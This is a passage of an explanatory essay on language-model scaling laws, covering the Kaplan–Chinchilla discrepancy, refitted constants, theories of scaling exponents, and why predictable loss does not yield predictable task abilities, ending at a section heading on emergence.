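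Tim Pearce and Jinyeop Song put more weight on how Kaplan's group counted parameters. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, they point out that the group left out embeddings, the parameters that convert tokens into numbers the network can use. They trained five tiny models and calculated *a* both ways from the same training runs. It was 0.49 with all the parameters included and 0.74 without the embeddings. Their simulation of models in Kaplan's size range gave a similar result.

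The two explanations overlap. Kaplan's raw measurements gave an exponent of 0.88, which his group corrected to 0.73 to account for batch size. Pearce and Song explain the corrected figure, while Porian and colleagues also explain the raw one. In both accounts, the errors mattered mostly in small models, and Kaplan's group extrapolated from its results to give advice about models more than a hundred times larger than any it had trained.

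### How precise are the constants?

DeepMind's first two methods supported about 20 tokens per parameter, but the fitted constants in its formula implied about 70 for a model with Chinchilla's compute. DeepMind had not published the underlying measurements, so Besiroglu and colleagues recovered them from a chart in the paper, reading each model's size and compute from a dot's position and its loss from the dot's colour.

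"Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt" found that DeepMind's fitting program averaged the errors over all the models instead of adding them up, which made the numbers so small that the program stopped before it reached the best answer. DeepMind's researchers confirmed this. Rounding added another error, because DeepMind's paper gives β, the exponent on the number of training tokens, as 0.28, when the unrounded value was 0.2849. At 100 billion tokens, the difference inflates the data term by about 13%. The corrected constants imply about 20 tokens per parameter, which agrees with DeepMind's other two methods.

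The early stop also made the results look far too precise. DeepMind had reported a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for a. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that a range that narrow would require about 600,000 training runs, but DeepMind had probably used fewer than 500. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) repeated the analysis with a more exact way of reading the chart. It found that the range should have been more than forty times wider, but its central estimate was still about 0.50.

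Refitting the constants changed the predicted losses but not the main advice. The table below compares the original and refitted constants, assuming that parameters and tokens grow at the same rate.

| | Chinchilla | 10 times the compute | 100 times the compute | Unlimited compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original constants (2022) | 1.94 | 1.86 | 1.81 | 1.69 |
| Refitted constants (2024) | 1.97 | 1.92 | 1.89 | 1.82 |

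The gap grows from 0.04 for Chinchilla to 0.13 for unlimited compute. With the original constants, a hundredfold increase in compute lowers the predicted loss to slightly below the minimum given by the refitted constants. That minimum is also uncertain, with a standard error of 0.03. B is even less certain, with an estimate of 2,085 and a standard error of 1,293. The formula can still fit the data well because a change in one constant can largely offset a change in another.

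Even small choices in fitting a scaling law can matter. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) shows that the law's constants depend on whether researchers fit the loss or its logarithm. Readers usually can't check such choices, because studies leave out too much information. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025) surveyed more than 50 scaling papers and found that most omitted details needed to reproduce their results.

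### Can small models reveal the law?

Small experiments take far less compute than large ones. If parameters and training tokens grow in proportion, doubling a model's size quadruples its training compute, so training a model with a billion parameters takes over 60,000 times as much compute as training one with 4 million. But many researchers have found scaling laws fitted to such small models unreliable.

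*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) argues that the main reason is poor tuning of hyperparameters. These are settings that developers choose before training, such as the batch size and the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the parameters. Lourie and colleagues fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters, checked them on models with 67 to 134 million, and tested them at 268 million.

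The results depended heavily on how many combinations of hyperparameters were tried for each model size before keeping the best. With 4 combinations, no scaling law was visible, and with 16 it still wasn't possible to estimate one reliably. With 64, a law was clearly visible but predicted the loss of larger models poorly. With 256, the law was accurate.

Small models need careful tuning because good settings are harder to find for them. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of the combinations of settings came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. If researchers try too few combinations, some small models will be better tuned than others, and those differences will hide the effect of size. Once the models were well tuned, other choices mattered less. For example, six ways of counting parameters all gave reasonable scaling laws. This test covered only how well the formula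 fits the loss, so the six might still lead to different advice about model size.

These results are encouraging, but the test model was only about eight times larger than the largest model used for the fit. Lourie and colleagues found a statistical limit when they extrapolated further. They fitted several laws, each to a separate sample of 128 runs. The laws agreed well near the data but gave widely different values for the irreducible loss. Far from the data, the other terms become small, so predictions there depend mostly on this poorly known value.

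The problem affects practical decisions, such as which model design to use. Lourie and colleagues compared two transformer designs that differ in where they place normalization layers, which keep the numbers inside the network within a manageable range. When they let each design have its own irreducible loss, the fitted curves crossed, so the design that did worse in the experiments was predicted to do better at larger scales. The curves didn't cross if both designs were assumed to have the same irreducible loss, and the results from small models weren't enough to tell which assumption was right.

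### Outside the range of the experiments

A scaling law describes models built in one way, so developers can expect it to hold only if they keep the mix of training text, the network design and the training method much the same as they scale up.

Hoffmann and colleagues repeated their second method on web pages and on computer code, and got 0.50 and 0.53 for a, close to their main result. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the formula to the web-page results, assuming equal exponents, and calculated that the best use of Gopher's compute would be a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 1.37 trillion tokens, almost exactly Chinchilla's figures. But these experiments used fresh text, and the formula treats every token as new, so it can overestimate the benefit of training a model on the same text many times.

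A different training method can considerably change the best balance between model size and training text. Diffusion language models fill in many parts of a text over several passes instead of writing it one token at a time. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found scaling exponents similar to those of ordinary models, but the best diffusion model for a given amount of compute needed 2.2 to 6.7 times as much text as Chinchilla's rule prescribes, and a correspondingly smaller network. Even a modest improvement in method can make an old law's predicted losses too high. DeepMind got a lower loss from models of the same size by replacing Adam, the procedure it had used to adjust Gopher's parameters, with a variant called AdamW.

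A scaling law can still fail at larger sizes when developers keep the training recipe the same. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested this on DeepMind's data. The formula described the data well when fitted to every model. But when the researchers fitted it only to the runs that used less compute and predicted the ones that used more, the errors grew with the gap in compute.

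In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues plotted the lowest loss for each amount of compute and found that the trend bent slightly, so forecasts based on the smallest models differed from those based on the largest. Porian and colleagues had more success when they used well-tuned models, correctly predicting the loss of a model trained with several times more compute than the others. Their curves extrapolated badly when they used poorly tuned models.

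A good fit is weak evidence about distant values because very different formulas can agree within the range of an experiment. Kaplan's group used a formula with no irreducible loss, in which ten times the compute always lowers the loss by about 11%. The essay *a quick note on ai scaling asymptotes* compares it with DeepMind's and shows that the two curves are similar for a while but end up far apart. Kaplan's curve falls below 1.69 at about 7 × 10²³ operations, only slightly more than Chinchilla used, and continues towards zero. (The two groups used different text, so the comparison is approximate.)

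Kaplan and colleagues knew that the loss could not fall to zero, but saw no sign in their data that the curve was levelling off. Porian and colleagues attribute this partly to Kaplan's team not counting the computation in the last layer, which happened to straighten the curve, and partly to the small size of the experiments. DeepMind's larger models came close enough to the irreducible loss for the levelling off to be visible.

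## Does any theory explain why scaling works?

The constants in a scaling law come from experiments, so nobody knows whether they will stay the same in models much larger than the ones tested. If researchers could calculate them from the properties of text or of neural networks, they could say when the law should hold. In 2026 one group calculated a scaling exponent from measurements of text, and it was close to the exponent they observed in small models. But several competing explanations of scaling have different implications for larger models.

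### From patterns in text to an exponent

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) studies how the loss falls when a developer has enough computing power but limited text. Its main idea is that a model trained on more text can use words further back.

Words are related even when they are some distance apart. Suppose "king" and "queen" each make up one in a thousand tokens. If they were unrelated, "queen" would come exactly ten tokens after "king" about once in every million positions. If it does so three times in a million, the difference, two in a million, measures how strongly the words are related at that distance. Cagnetta and colleagues calculated this difference for every pair of tokens and measured the strongest overall pattern at each distance. Its strength fell roughly as n^(−β), where n is the distance in tokens.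 (This β is unrelated to the β in DeepMind's formula.)

A model can't learn a pattern if chance variation in the training text hides it. As in an opinion poll, chance errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so in a text of D tokens they are proportional to 1/√D. A pattern at distance n becomes detectable when n^(−β) is larger than this. The furthest useful distance, n*, therefore grows with the amount of text:

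n* ∝ D^(1/(2β))

The next step is to measure how much the extra context helps. Even a perfect predictor would have some loss if it could see only the last n tokens. This loss, the conditional entropy, falls towards a minimum as n grows, and the part above the minimum shrinks roughly as n^(−γ). Putting n* in place of n gives the excess loss of a model trained on D tokens:

L − L_min ∝ D^(−γ/(2β))

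One of the two datasets was TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. For these stories, β was 0.88, so a pattern twice as far back is about 54% as strong. A model needs 3.4 times as much text to detect it, because chance errors must also shrink to 54% of their size. γ was 0.325, so doubling the useful context lowers the excess loss by about 20%.

For the stories, ten times as much text makes the useful context 3.7 times as long and reduces the excess loss by 35%. For the other dataset, WikiText, which consists of Wikipedia articles, the excess loss falls by 28%. Halving the excess loss would take about 42 times as much text for the stories and nearly 140 times as much for WikiText.

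This derivation assumes that a model quickly learns to use whatever context its training text makes available. If it learns slowly, the speed of that learning sets the exponent instead. Cagnetta and colleagues expect this in shallow networks and in simple models that count word sequences. In their transformers, the losses for contexts of up to 12 tokens fell faster than the predicted rate for the overall loss, as the assumption requires.

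### How good is the prediction?

To test the formula, Cagnetta and colleagues trained models on different amounts of text and measured how fast the loss fell.

| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| γ | 0.325 | 0.265 |
| β | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Predicted exponent, γ/(2β) | 0.185 | 0.141 |
| Predicted range | 0.172–0.198 | 0.116–0.166 |
| Observed range, five smallest training sets | 0.177–0.195 | 0.132–0.155 |
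| Observed range, all training sets in the comparison | 0.149–0.175 | 0.147–0.161 |

The predicted and observed ranges overlap in every case. For TinyStories, though, the observed exponent falls as the comparison includes larger training sets, and the middle of the final range is about 0.16. The formula should fail once n* approaches the longest context a model can read, which may explain some of the decline.

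A single exponent could match by luck, so Cagnetta and colleagues' second test is more convincing. They plotted a separate loss curve for each context length n. The curves looked very different, but the theory implies that they should coincide if the amount of text is divided by n^(2β) and the loss is multiplied by n^γ. The rescaled curves coincided for both datasets, and usually spread apart again when the researchers changed β or γ by more than the measurement error. The exception was a model based on Meta's LLaMA design, whose curves for TinyStories lined up best with a β of 0.6 to 0.7, well below the measured value.

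Measuring γ depends on trained models more than the formula suggests. Nobody can measure the entropy for long contexts by counting, because even a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens allows about 550 billion three-token contexts. Cagnetta and colleagues instead used the losses of their own best-trained models as estimates. Several network designs gave similar values, which suggests that γ is a property of the text. But a developer would still have to train a good model on plenty of text before using the formula to make predictions. For WikiText, only the first three points on the curve had stabilized enough to use.

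The experiments were also small. Most of the GPT-2-style models had about 98 million parameters, and the largest had 600 million. Even the models trained on the most text could use only a few tens of tokens of context, while current commercial models can process more than 100,000 tokens at once and are trained on trillions. The theory doesn't cover what happens when a developer adds parameters or compute instead of text. It also doesn't give the minimum loss, so it can't be used to settle the disagreement over where DeepMind's curve levels off.

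### Other explanations

**Skills.** In 2023 Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed that models learn many separate skills, starting with the ones they need most often. Suppose the second most common skill is needed a quarter as often as the first, the third a ninth as often, and so on. Once a model has learned the first n skills, the rest account for a share of the text roughly proportional to 1/n, so the loss falls along a smooth curve even though the model learns each skill separately. Cagnetta and colleagues note that other researchers have proved versions of this for simplified learning problems. To predict an exponent for real text, someone would have to identify the skills and work out how often each is needed.

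**Superposition.** Yizhou Liu and colleagues proposed an explanation in 2025 that depends more on the network than on the text. At each layer, a network describes a token with a list of numbers, whose length is the network's width. It represents each feature of the text as a direction in the space of these numbers. A network with a width of 1,000 has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to each other, but it needs to represent many more features than that, so the directions overlap and the features interfere with each other. *Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026) explains that the resulting error is inversely proportional to width for a broad range of data, so doubling the width would halve this part of the loss.

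A model's loss can follow a power law even when its training data contains no obvious power laws. According to Cagnetta and colleagues, Maissam Barkeshli and colleagues found this in 2026 using artificial data, including random walks, which are sequences made by moving at random from point to point in a network. Many explanations of scaling start from power laws in language, such as the way word frequencies fall from the most common word to the rarest. The finding doesn't rule out that these patterns matter for language models, but it does mean that a power law in the loss is weak evidence that a power law in the text caused it.

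**Limited capacity.** In *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, Enoch and Dohmatob (2026) analysed a model much simpler than a transformer, which predicts each word only from the one before. They gave each word a fixed, random representation and calculated how much error comes from giving that representation too few dimensions. Their formulas closely matched experiments on WikiText-2 and OpenWebText2, a collection of web pages. The model has no attention and can't learn better representations, so the result shows that limited capacity can produce scaling, but not that it is the main cause in a transformer.

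### Why the explanation matters for forecasts

Enoch and Dohmatob point out that too little data, too narrow a representation or unfinished training can produce similar learning curves. A developer could fit the same kind of formula in all three cases, but would need to change something different in each to keep the loss falling. The curve would also stop being reliable at a different point in each case.

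The largest disagreement is about whether exponents depend on the text at all. Liu and Gore argue that in current language models they don't. They trace the exponent for training time to softmax, the function that turns a network's outputs into probabilities. As a model's predictions become more confident, the signal used to adjust its parameters gets weaker, which slows learning at a rate that gives an exponent of one third. In large-scale training, where models see most text only once, the amount of text grows roughly in proportion to training time, so the exponent for text should be the same.

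They combine this with the error from limited width and a similar error from limited depth, the number of layers. If a developer increases width and depth together, the number of parameters, N, grows as the cube of the width, so an error inversely proportional to width is proportional to N^(−1/3). When parameters and tokens grow at the same rate, the excess loss falls with compute, C, as C^(−1/6). The exponent of 1/6 is close to the 0.17 and 0.14 that follow from DeepMind's original fit.

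Some evidence supports this view. Liu and Gore let the exponent for training time vary in four models from Pythia, a family of openly available language models, and got values between 0.31 and 0.37. DeepMind's exponent for text was 0.28 originally and 0.37 when refitted. But Liu and Gore left out the DeepMind runs with the least training text, which clearly didn't follow their formula, and the Pythia models covered too narrow a range of sizes to test width and depth well. They present the idea as a plausible hypothesis that needs more verification.

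With an exponent of one third, extra text would help much more. Ten times as much text would cut the part of the loss due to limited training by 54%, compared with 28% to 35% in the theory of Cagnetta and colleagues. A thousand times as much would leave 10% of that part, compared with 28% for the TinyStories exponent and 38% for the WikiText one.

Both theories could be right about different stages of training. Liu and Gore suggest that exponents depend on the data early on, when a model spreads its probabilities widely, and approach one third later, when its predictions are more confident. In that case, a forecast based on early training would underestimate later improvement. The two theories also differ on the importance of new text. Cagnetta and colleagues studied models that were trained on the same text at least eight times and were still limited by how much text they had. Liu and Gore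 think large-scale training is limited mainly by the number of training steps, so developers with enough varied text may be able to make progress by reusing it.

Each theory also has points where its predictions could stop holding. In WikiText, the relationships between words weaken with distance, at one rate up to about 32 tokens and at a different rate beyond that. Cagnetta and colleagues used only the first rate, because their models rarely benefited from longer contexts. If their theory is right, the scaling exponent should change once a model is trained on enough text to use words further back.

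Enoch and Dohmatob's results depend on how quickly word frequencies fall. Under Zipf's law, the i-th most common word has a frequency proportional to i^(−α). If α is above 1, the error from limited capacity follows a power law. If α is exactly 1, each tenfold increase in the width of the representation removes about the same amount of error, rather than the same percentage, until the width approaches the size of the vocabulary. If α is below 1 and the vocabulary is very large, increasing the width hardly helps until it is a sizeable share of the vocabulary size. In both of their collections of real text, α was about 0.94, close to the value of 1 where the behaviour changes.

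### Can there be a theory of deep learning?

In April 2026, fourteen researchers argued in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) that these partial results will develop into a proper science, which they call "learning mechanics". (Deep learning is the training of neural networks with many layers.) They expect it to resemble the branches of physics that describe large numbers of particles through averages such as temperature and pressure. They think the obstacle is complexity rather than a lack of information, since researchers know the rule that changes the parameters during training and can record every number in the network.

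They give five lines of evidence. The first is that researchers can solve some simplified networks exactly. For example, if every layer only multiplies and adds its inputs, researchers can use theory to predict the order in which the network learns parts of a task, starting with the strongest patterns.

Very large networks can also be easier to analyse than small ones, just as it is easier to describe a gas with the ideal gas law than to track each molecule. Theorists studying hypothetical networks of infinite width found that the size of the initial parameters can determine whether a network develops new internal features or barely changes the ones it started with.

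Their third line of evidence is that some measurements follow simple laws. Scaling laws are the best-known example, but theorists have a better explanation for another, which concerns how sharply the loss curves during training. In the basic form of training, each step moves the parameters downhill on the loss by the slope times the learning rate, η. Suppose the loss near its lowest point is ½sx², where x is the distance from that point and s is the sharpness of the curve. One step changes x to (1 − ηs)x. If s is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots and lands further from the lowest point than it started. With a learning rate of 0.01, the limit is 200. In experiments that used all the training data at every step, the sharpness rose to about 2/η and then stayed close to it. Theorists can now explain why it stays there, but not why it rises in realistic networks.

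Fourth, theory has made some training settings easier to choose. A method called maximal update parameterization adjusts settings according to a network's width, so developers can find a good learning rate on a narrow network and use it on a wide one. This addresses part of the tuning problem that makes scaling laws from small models unreliable.

The last line of evidence is that networks with different designs and training data often develop similar internal representations, which suggests a common cause. But the measured similarity depends heavily on the method of comparison.

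Simon and colleagues call current understanding "primitive" and say that theory plays little part in the everyday work of training networks. They write that "we still do not know" why loss follows a power law or what sets the exponent. They mention the work of Cagnetta and colleagues as progress, but list predicting exponents among ten open problems that they expect a theory to solve within the next decade.

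One reason to doubt that a theory will emerge is that good researchers have tried to develop one for decades without success. Simon and colleagues answer that large, successful networks are recent, that many more people now study them, and that major sciences usually took several decades to develop. This is a fair reply to the claim that past failure proves a theory impossible, but it gives little reason to expect one by a particular date.

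Another objection is that theorists understand only systems far simpler than a modern language model. Simon and colleagues agree that a theory of such models will take a long time, but argue that theories of individual parts can be useful before then, as maximal update parameterization already is. Some people think the real need is for a theory of data, and Simon and colleagues reply that both kinds of theory are necessary. Others expect AI to work out the theory before people do. Simon and colleagues think that people and AI will probably make the breakthroughs together, and that humans need a theory they can understand in order to oversee AI.

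They also argue that such regular losses strongly suggest a simple explanation. Physics has many examples, such as Kepler's laws of planetary motion, which Newton later explained with gravity. But the Titius–Bode rule, an 18th-century formula for the planets' distances from the Sun, also fitted well for a time. It came close to the distance of Uranus, discovered in 1781, but put the next planet, Neptune, at about 39 times the Earth's distance, when the actual figure is about 30. Astronomers still don't agree on why the rule worked for the earlier planets.

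### A theory of loss is not a theory of abilities

The most important objection for policy is that these theories describe averages over a model's parameters and predictions, while people care about what the model does. Simon and colleagues reply by comparing the study of neural networks to physics, biology and psychology. Learning mechanics is the physics. Mechanistic interpretability is the biology, and it tries to identify the features and processes inside a trained network that produce its behaviour. They put a model's capabilities and goals under psychology, the level furthest from learning mechanics.

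They hope interpretability will connect the other two levels, but say it is still largely qualitative. Learning mechanics could become much more accurate without making that connection, so even with an exact theory of loss, a government might not be able to tell whether a planned model could help someone attack a power grid.

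## Why does a predictable loss not give predictable abilities?

In early 2022 researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gave a clear account of the gap between loss and abilities and of why it matters for policy. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, argued that a developer can predict a model's loss before training it, but not its particular abilities. They compared this to the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than the conditions on a given day. For example, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time, while the version with 175 billion parameters managed 80%. (Researchers disagree about how sudden such jumps really are.)

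Ganguli and colleagues worried that this combination gives companies strong reasons to build and release models without knowing everything the models can do. A large training run is a safer investment when its loss is predictable, so more companies will pay for one. But they will find it hard to foresee what will happen when they release the model, because its abilities are unpredictable. The paper recommended publicly funded computing power for academic researchers and more "red teaming", in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave before its release. It also called for tools that search for new abilities instead of only testing for known ones, and for a systematic study of which abilities appear abruptly and whether anything gives advance warning.

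### What the average leaves out

The loss is an average over all tokens, but a given task may depend on only a few of them. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and scaling up the model raises the probability it assigns to the correct answer from 1% to 90%. The loss on that token falls from 4.61 to 0.11, but this lowers the average loss by only 0.00045. A developer would probably not notice such a small change in the average, even though the model has gone from almost always failing at sums to usually getting them right.

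In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) looked for more informative tokens. They gave each model worked solutions that three strong reasoning models had written for hard problems, and recorded how well it predicted every token. From these predictions they calculated 80 measures, such as how often the model's first choice matched the solution on rare tokens. They used combinations of these measures to rank 18 reasoning models on six difficult benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming.

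A rank correlation of 1 means the predicted order is exactly right, and 0 means it is no better than chance. Ranking the models by their loss on ordinary web pages gave a correlation of 0.36. The best combination of measures reached 0.81 on benchmarks that the researchers had not used to choose it.

Part of that improvement came from fitting the combination to scores on the other benchmarks, which the ranking by loss didn't use. A single measure chosen in the same way gave a correlation of 0.54. An existing method that calculates a weighted loss on expert solutions reached only 0.33, so choosing more relevant text was not enough either. The models came from six families and had different post-training, which made them harder to compare than small and large versions of the same model.

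### From probabilities to a test score

A developer who could predict exactly how likely a model is to give the right answer might still be unable to predict its score on a multiple-choice test. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced this problem through the steps of the scoring.

The scoring program converts the loss on the correct answer into that answer's probability among everything the model might write next. It then calculates each option's share of the total probability of all the options. It counts the option with the largest share as the model's choice and gives one point if that option is correct and none if it is wrong.

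Here is an invented example with four options, of which A is correct:

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of A (correct) | 4% | 8% |
| Probability of B | 3% | 10% |
| Probability of C | 2% | 1% |
| Probability of D | 1% | 1% |
| Loss on the correct answer | 3.22 | 2.53 |
| A's share of the four options | 40% | 40% |
| Score | 1 | 0 |

The larger model is twice as likely to write the correct answer, and its loss on that answer is lower, as we would expect from a scaling law. But it is even more likely to write B, a wrong answer, so it gets the question wrong. To predict the score, a forecaster would also have to know how the probabilities of the wrong answers change.

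Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on five families of openly available models and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they calculated the correlation between the models' results and their training compute. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions unrelated to Chollet's ARC puzzles, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions when they measured the loss on the correct answer. That fell to about 40% of the questions when they measured the correct answer's share of the probability given to all the options, and the correlations were weaker still for the final score. The other benchmarks showed similar patterns.

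These changes don't necessarily cancel out over a long test. If a model moves probability from C to B, it may lose a question it would have got right. Moving the same amount from B to C on another question gains nothing if the model was already going to choose A. The researchers also tried the Brier score, which accounts for the model's confidence in each option, but it didn't restore the relationship with compute.

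Schaeffer and colleagues suggest forecasting the probability of each wrong answer separately. This may be possible, because the probabilities of right and wrong answers tended to rise together as compute increased. But models that gave the correct answer the same probability could differ by several orders of magnitude in the probability they gave the wrong ones. Nobody has yet shown that the method works.

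### Post-training and tools

A scaling law for loss describes a model at the end of pre-training, so it leaves out the gains from post-training, tools and longer reasoning. For example, if developers connect a model to a calculator, its loss on ordinary text stays the same, but the model may now do well on a test of long multiplication.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, measured how much models with the same pre-training compute can achieve after post-training. They combined about 5,000 existing sets of test results with more than 2,000 new ones, mostly for openly available models. For each of six benchmarks and each amount of compute, they estimated the score that only 2% of post-trained models would exceed. For models pre-trained with 10²⁴ operations, this score was 83% on IFEval (a test of following precise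 instructions), 54% on the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark, and 42% on GPQA.

The benefit of post-training depended on the subject. Base models already scored close to this upper limit on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions, but well below it on mathematics and following instructions. A forecast based on pre-training might therefore be reasonable for a test of knowledge but much too low for a test of mathematics.

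Base models trained with more compute often scored lower than those trained with less. The upper limit of post-trained models' scores rose much more consistently with compute. Compute is therefore a better guide to the scores developers can achieve with a good post-training method than to the score of a particular base model.

Zhang and colleagues also checked whether a limit estimated from older models held for newer ones with similar compute. It held on four of the six benchmarks, where the share of newer models below the limit was within two percentage points of the expected 98%. But in mathematics the limit kept rising, and the estimate based on models evaluated up to June 2024 was too low for those evaluated in the next three months. These tests covered only amounts of compute that the older models had already used, so they give no evidence about larger models. The limit also depends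 on the methods developers have tried, and a better method could raise it for every amount of compute.

### Changing the data or the test

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) measured how often task scores follow a simple trend. They used results from Samir Gadre and colleagues, who had trained models on several collections of text and tested them on 46 tasks. On only 18 of the tasks (39%) did scores improve smoothly enough for a simple formula based on loss to describe them. On the others, scores fell as the loss improved, rose and then fell, jumped abruptly, showed no trend or were too noisy to describe.

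The 39% is the share of tasks on which performance followed a predictable formula, not the share on which larger models do better. A task with an abrupt jump counts as irregular even if every large model does well on it. The figure also depends on the choice of tasks and the kind of formula. Still, a developer who assumed that each new task would follow such a formula would have been wrong about most of them.

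The trend can also depend on which text researchers use to measure the loss. Gadre's group trained some models on C4, a collection of web pages, and others on a collection called RedPajama. Lourie and colleagues compared the models' scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible continuation. Both sets of models followed the same curve when they measured loss on C4, but when they measured it on computer code, the C4 models scored far higher than RedPajama models with the same loss. This is probably because C4 contains little code, so the models trained on it predicted code badly without being any worse at HellaSwag. On CoQA, a test of answering conversational questions about a passage, changing the text used to measure loss reversed which training collection looked better.

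Small differences in testing also mattered. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that both Gadre's group and another team had used, and highlighted three where the two teams' results showed different trends. On one of these, CommonsenseQA, Gadre's group used fewer answer choices, and its scores rose and fell as the loss improved, while the other team's scores followed a clean curve. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the other team's results showed no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses for one to appear.

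Loss is a much better guide to abilities when the training data stay the same. Lourie and colleagues note that Mengzhou Xia, Zhengxiao Du, Gadre and their colleagues all found that models with equal loss tend to have similar task scores, even if one model is larger and the other was trained on more text. A small model trained for longer should therefore have roughly the same abilities as a larger model with the same loss. But this is only a tendency, and Patel and colleagues cite 2023 work by Hong Liu and colleagues in which models with nearly identical loss performed quite differently.

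### Forecasts that worked

Researchers at Apple skipped the loss and predicted task scores directly from training compute. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, carried out 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters, trained on up to 350 billion tokens. For each of twelve benchmarks, they fitted this formula:

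−ln Q = A/C^α

Q is the fraction of questions a model gets right, C is its training compute, and A and α are constants for that benchmark. For multiple-choice tests, Q is first adjusted for guessing, so that a model choosing at random scores 0. With four options, a raw score of 70% becomes 60%.

The formula gives an S-shaped curve. Each tenfold increase in compute raises the score a little at first, then more, then less again as the score approaches 100%. Suppose α is 0.2 and a model scores 50%. A model with a thousandth of its compute would score 6%, one with a hundredth would score 18%, and one with a tenth would score 33%. A model with 10 times its compute would score 65%, and one with 100 times would score 76%.

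Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula to models trained with up to 6 × 10²¹ operations and predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as many. The average error was about 2 percentage points. The error was half a point on SciQ, a set of science questions, and 5.6 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In a separate comparison, the direct formula missed by 1.5 points on average. Methods that first predicted the model's loss on the correct answers and then converted it into a score missed by 4.4 to 4.7 points. The researchers think the indirect methods did worse because errors in the first step carried over into the second.

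They also predicted the chance that a model would solve a problem from HumanEval, a set of programming problems, in at least one of several attempts. Their estimates for larger models and more attempts were off by an average of 2.8 points. So extra inference compute doesn't always make abilities harder to predict.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), by the same researchers as the pessimistic study and two others, describes a more flexible method. They trained a small neural network on the records of 144 training runs, covering six model sizes and 24 text collections. Given a model's task scores during the first 20% of a new run, along with its loss on individual tokens, the network predicted the scores for the rest of the run.

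Across 66 tasks, the network's average error was 1.99 percentage points. A standard S-shaped curve relating loss to scores had an error of 3.56 points, even though Hu and colleagues gave it the true future loss. The network also worked on models of up to 12 billion parameters, although the largest model in its training records had 1 billion. It correctly predicted which of two runs would finish with the higher score 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the standard curve.

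About 90% of the improvement came from using earlier scores on the same task, and the other 10% from the losses on individual tokens. Averaging the losses therefore throws away useful information, but this was a fairly small part of the problem in this experiment. All 66 tasks involved choosing between fixed answers, so the method may not work as well for writing or programming. It also needs a model that is already in training, so it can't help someone decide whether to start training one.

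### When can a developer trust a forecast?

These results conflict less than they seem to, because Krajewski and colleagues kept the training method and the mix of text constant, whereas Lourie and colleagues compared results across different collections of text and ways of testing. Krajewski's group reports predictable scores only for a fixed mix of data and for models past a certain scale, which differs from task to task.

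Both parts of this condition matter. The main experiments used a mix of 75% web text, 15% code and 10% mathematics. When the group trained models on C4 alone, the models scored no better than chance on mathematics and programming, so there was no trend to extend. Even in the main experiments, the researchers fitted the formula only to models that scored at least 5 points above chance. A developer therefore can't use this method to predict when models will first succeed at a task that all current models fail.

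How far a forecast extends beyond its data also matters. The Apple group predicted up to 6.7 times beyond its data, but even the largest model in its study used only about a fifteenth of Chinchilla's compute. Hu and colleagues predicted a full training run from its first fifth. Patel and colleagues report forecasts over an 18-fold increase in compute, with about half the error of other methods.

The Apple formula shows why longer forecasts are harder. Suppose models now score 5% on a task and a developer knows only that α is between 0.18 and 0.22. With 6.7 times the compute, the predicted score is between 12% and 14%. With 1,000 times the compute, it is between 42% and 52%, if the formula still holds. Long forecasts can still succeed. Krajewski and colleagues note that OpenAI predicted GPT-4's average performance on HumanEval from models trained with up to 1,000 times less compute. But OpenAI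 controlled the training method and had chosen the test in advance. It also found that results on individual problems could get worse with scale even when the average improved smoothly.

All of these methods need a list of tasks, but people can ask a language model for anything they can put into words. Ganguli and colleagues give the example of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game whose developers had fine-tuned GPT-3 for role-playing. Players found that with the right inputs they could get the game to discuss any topic, which gave them access to far more of GPT-3's abilities than the game's developers intended.

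Ganguli and colleagues also tested an ability that nobody had set out to give a language model. They showed models short descriptions of people arrested in Florida and asked whether each person would commit another crime within two years. They chose this task because they think no one should use language models for it. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time, close to the 66% achieved by COMPAS, a risk-scoring program whose accuracy and racial bias had already drawn criticism.

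When the descriptions mentioned race, the largest model was 2.21 times as likely to wrongly predict a new crime for Black defendants as for white ones, compared with 1.92 times for COMPAS. The data have serious flaws, so these figures are weak evidence of how such a system would perform in a real court. But the bias began to grow only at about 12 billion parameters, so a developer who checked smaller models for it could easily have missed it.

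## Do new abilities appear suddenly as models grow?

When researchers give the same test to larger and larger models, the scores sometimes stay at the level of guessing for several sizes and then climb steeply. Researchers call this pattern emergence. Since 2022 they have disagreed about whether models gain abilities this abruptly or improve steadily in ways the scoring doesn't show.

### The claim

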